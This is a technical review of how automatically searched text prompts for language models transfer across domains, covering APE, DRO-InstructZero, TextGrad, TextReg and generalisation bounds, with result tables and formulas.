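Some text prompts come from an automatic search. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, studied APE, which uses a language model to generate instructions from labelled examples and keeps the one that scores best. They used GPT-3.5 and tested 30 source-target pairs drawn from 16 datasets and six tasks. For each dataset, they ran the search five times with different samples.

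The table shows average accuracy on sentiment. Rows are source datasets, columns are targets, and bold figures are for prompts from the target dataset itself.

| Source | Yelp | Flipkart | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | **79.7** | 78.4 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Flipkart | 69.1 | **85.1** | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| IMDB | 71.1 | 76.9 | **91.9** | 90.4 |
| Amazon | 75.5 | 85.6 | 91.5 | **93.5** |

The average transfer loss is 5.5 points, not far below the 7.0 points for P-tuning v2 in the RoBERTa-large experiments. We can't rank the two kinds of prompt from these figures because the models and datasets differ, but losses of this size can occur even with readable prompts and a stronger model.

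Accuracy on the source domain also did not predict which prompts would transfer. Across the five IMDB prompts, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on IMDB film reviews but 13.4 on Flipkart product reviews.

Prompts transferred much better between inference datasets. On HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, prompts from RTE scored 67.2%, compared with 68.4% for prompts from HANS itself. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset, prompts from MNLI scored 45.4% and prompts from ANLI 46.0%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the losses were small because of GPT-3.5's general ability.

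The largest loss occurred when the form of the answer changed. In DROP, a question-answering dataset, some answers are numbers and others are text. On questions with text answers, prompts found using numerical questions scored an F1 of 20.1, while prompts found using text questions scored 63.1. The search on numerical questions may have found instructions to answer with a number. On numerical questions, prompts found using text questions beat those found using numerical questions by 5.8 points.

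For sentiment, transfer was generally best between datasets with similar wording and class proportions, but these two measures did not explain the results on every task. Varied source data may also help. Prompts from OpenbookQA, the most varied of three commonsense datasets, did better on the other two than those datasets' own prompts.

Li, Wang and colleagues' remedy uses unlabelled texts from the target domain. They label each text with several prompts, keep the labels that enough prompts agree on, and run a new prompt search on these labelled texts and the source data. This improved accuracy on the target domain, but it is a form of domain adaptation because it uses texts from that domain.

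*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for the prompt with the best worst-case score over a set of distributions close to the evaluation data, rather than for one suited to a particular target. On a debugging task, this gained about 25 points under domain shift. The protection this gives depends on which distributions are in the set. If closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the evaluation data, a common choice, the set contains only reweighted versions of those data. For example, if the evaluation data were film reviews, the set would include those reviews in new proportions but no camera reviews.

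### Prompts that grow longer and narrower

Another kind of search repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to mistakes. In TextGrad, a language model criticises the wrong answers and revises the prompt to prevent them. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such prompts collect rules that help with only a few training examples. In an object-counting task, for example, "count tomatoes as vegetables" applies to far fewer questions than "list each item before counting".

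They define a prompt's inefficiency as

$$I(p) = |p|\,\big(1 - \bar s(p)\big)$$

where |*p*| is its length in tokens and *s̄* is the average relevance of its rules to the inputs, from 0 to 1. A 100-token prompt with an average relevance of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 20, and a 300-token prompt with an average of 0.4 has one of 180. Fu and colleagues don't calculate *s̄* in practice. GPT-4o judges only whether a revision has made the rules narrower, so the evidence for growing length is firmer than the evidence for narrowing.

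Their method, TextReg, changes the rewriting process in three ways:

1. It discards criticism that concerns only particular examples or style, and favours advice that keeps recurring.
2. It compares each new prompt with the previous one and asks for a shorter or more general version if the prompt has grown by more than 20% or become narrower.
3. It makes the next revision using both the remaining criticism and this request.

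The experiments used 36 training examples over 12 steps. The source tasks included ordering three objects from clues and tracking three objects through a series of swaps. The unseen tests used five or seven objects, which made the problems harder without changing their subject. The table gives results for seven objects, averaged over both tasks and two models, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B. REVOLVE is a variant that also takes into account how the model's answers change between steps.

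| Prompt | Tokens | Accuracy with seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41 | 42.0 |
| TextGrad | 351 | 39.8 |
| REVOLVE | 131 | 43.9 |
| TextReg | 160 | 47.0 |

With Qwen2.5 7B, TextGrad raised accuracy on three-object problems from 91.0% to 92.2% for ordering and from 84.5% to 89.8% for tracking. It improved on these source problems but did worse on the harder ones, which is consistent with overfitting.

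Prompt length is not the only cause of the drop in accuracy. TextReg's prompts were longer than REVOLVE's but 3 points more accurate. TextGrad's prompt had already reached 246 tokens after three steps, when accuracy was 43.0%, but accuracy fell only in the last three steps.

The same long prompts helped other models. With Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 Mini, TextGrad's prompts averaged 64.1% on the seven-object problems, compared with 59.6% for a plain instruction to think step by step. So a prompt that looks overfitted on one model can still be useful on another.

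Extra computation also explains much of TextReg's advantage. Over all four models and both harder versions of each task, TextGrad averaged 53.2% and TextReg 60.2%. When Fu and colleagues let TextGrad choose among several revisions at each step, using slightly more GPT-4o calls than TextReg, its average rose to 57.9%. A simple length penalty instead raised TextGrad's average to 55.5%.

Searching for better prompts may improve results little even when the dataset stays the same. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tuned and tested prompts for GPT-4o-mini on the same six datasets. The prompts found by search averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, compared with 74.5% for the zero-shot prompts. Retrieving five similar worked examples for each input gave up to 78.3%, but none of the differences between the best and second-best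 methods that they tested was statistically significant.

### Why the generalisation bounds don't cover a new domain

A generalisation bound limits how far a prompt's error on new examples can exceed its error on the training examples. Yu and colleagues prove one for text prompts of up to *L* tokens. Let *A* be the share of examples on which the prompt achieves a chosen loss or better, *T* the vocabulary size and *N* the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

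$$|A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{train}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{8L\ln(T+1)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a 20-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 takes about 183,000 examples. With 64 examples, the bound is 5.4, which gives no information because the two shares can't differ by more than 1.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, obtain useful bounds from far fewer examples by taking into account how natural a prompt is. They start from a standard result. For a single prompt *h* and *m* examples, with *R* for the error rate, it has the form

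$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \le R_{\text{train}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(h) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here *P*(*h*) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt without using the examples in the bound. A short, predictable instruction has a higher *P*(*h*) and therefore a tighter bound. Adding a task description to the model's input raises the probability of relevant prompts.

Madras and colleagues tested a related bound on hate-speech detection with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A search that minimised the bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a training error of 13.1%, a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer definition of hate speech, with a lower training error of 8.7% but a higher test error of 14.1%. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the shorter prompt may not be better.

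Like Yu and colleagues' bound, this one covers only test examples from the same distribution as the training data. The error on a target domain has another component:

$$R_{\text{target}} = R_{\text{train}} + \big[R_{\text{source}} - R_{\text{train}}\big] + \big[R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The bounds limit the first bracket, which shrinks as the training set grows. The second bracket is the source-target drop, which more source examples may not reduce. Both theorems could still hold if the hate-speech prompt had an error of 11% on comments like those in its dataset and 40% on a gaming forum with different slang.

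A bound for the forum would require an assumption about how its comments relate to the source, such as a limit on the distance between domains in Ben-David's inequality. A labelled sample from the forum could also provide a bound, but the forum would then no longer be unseen.
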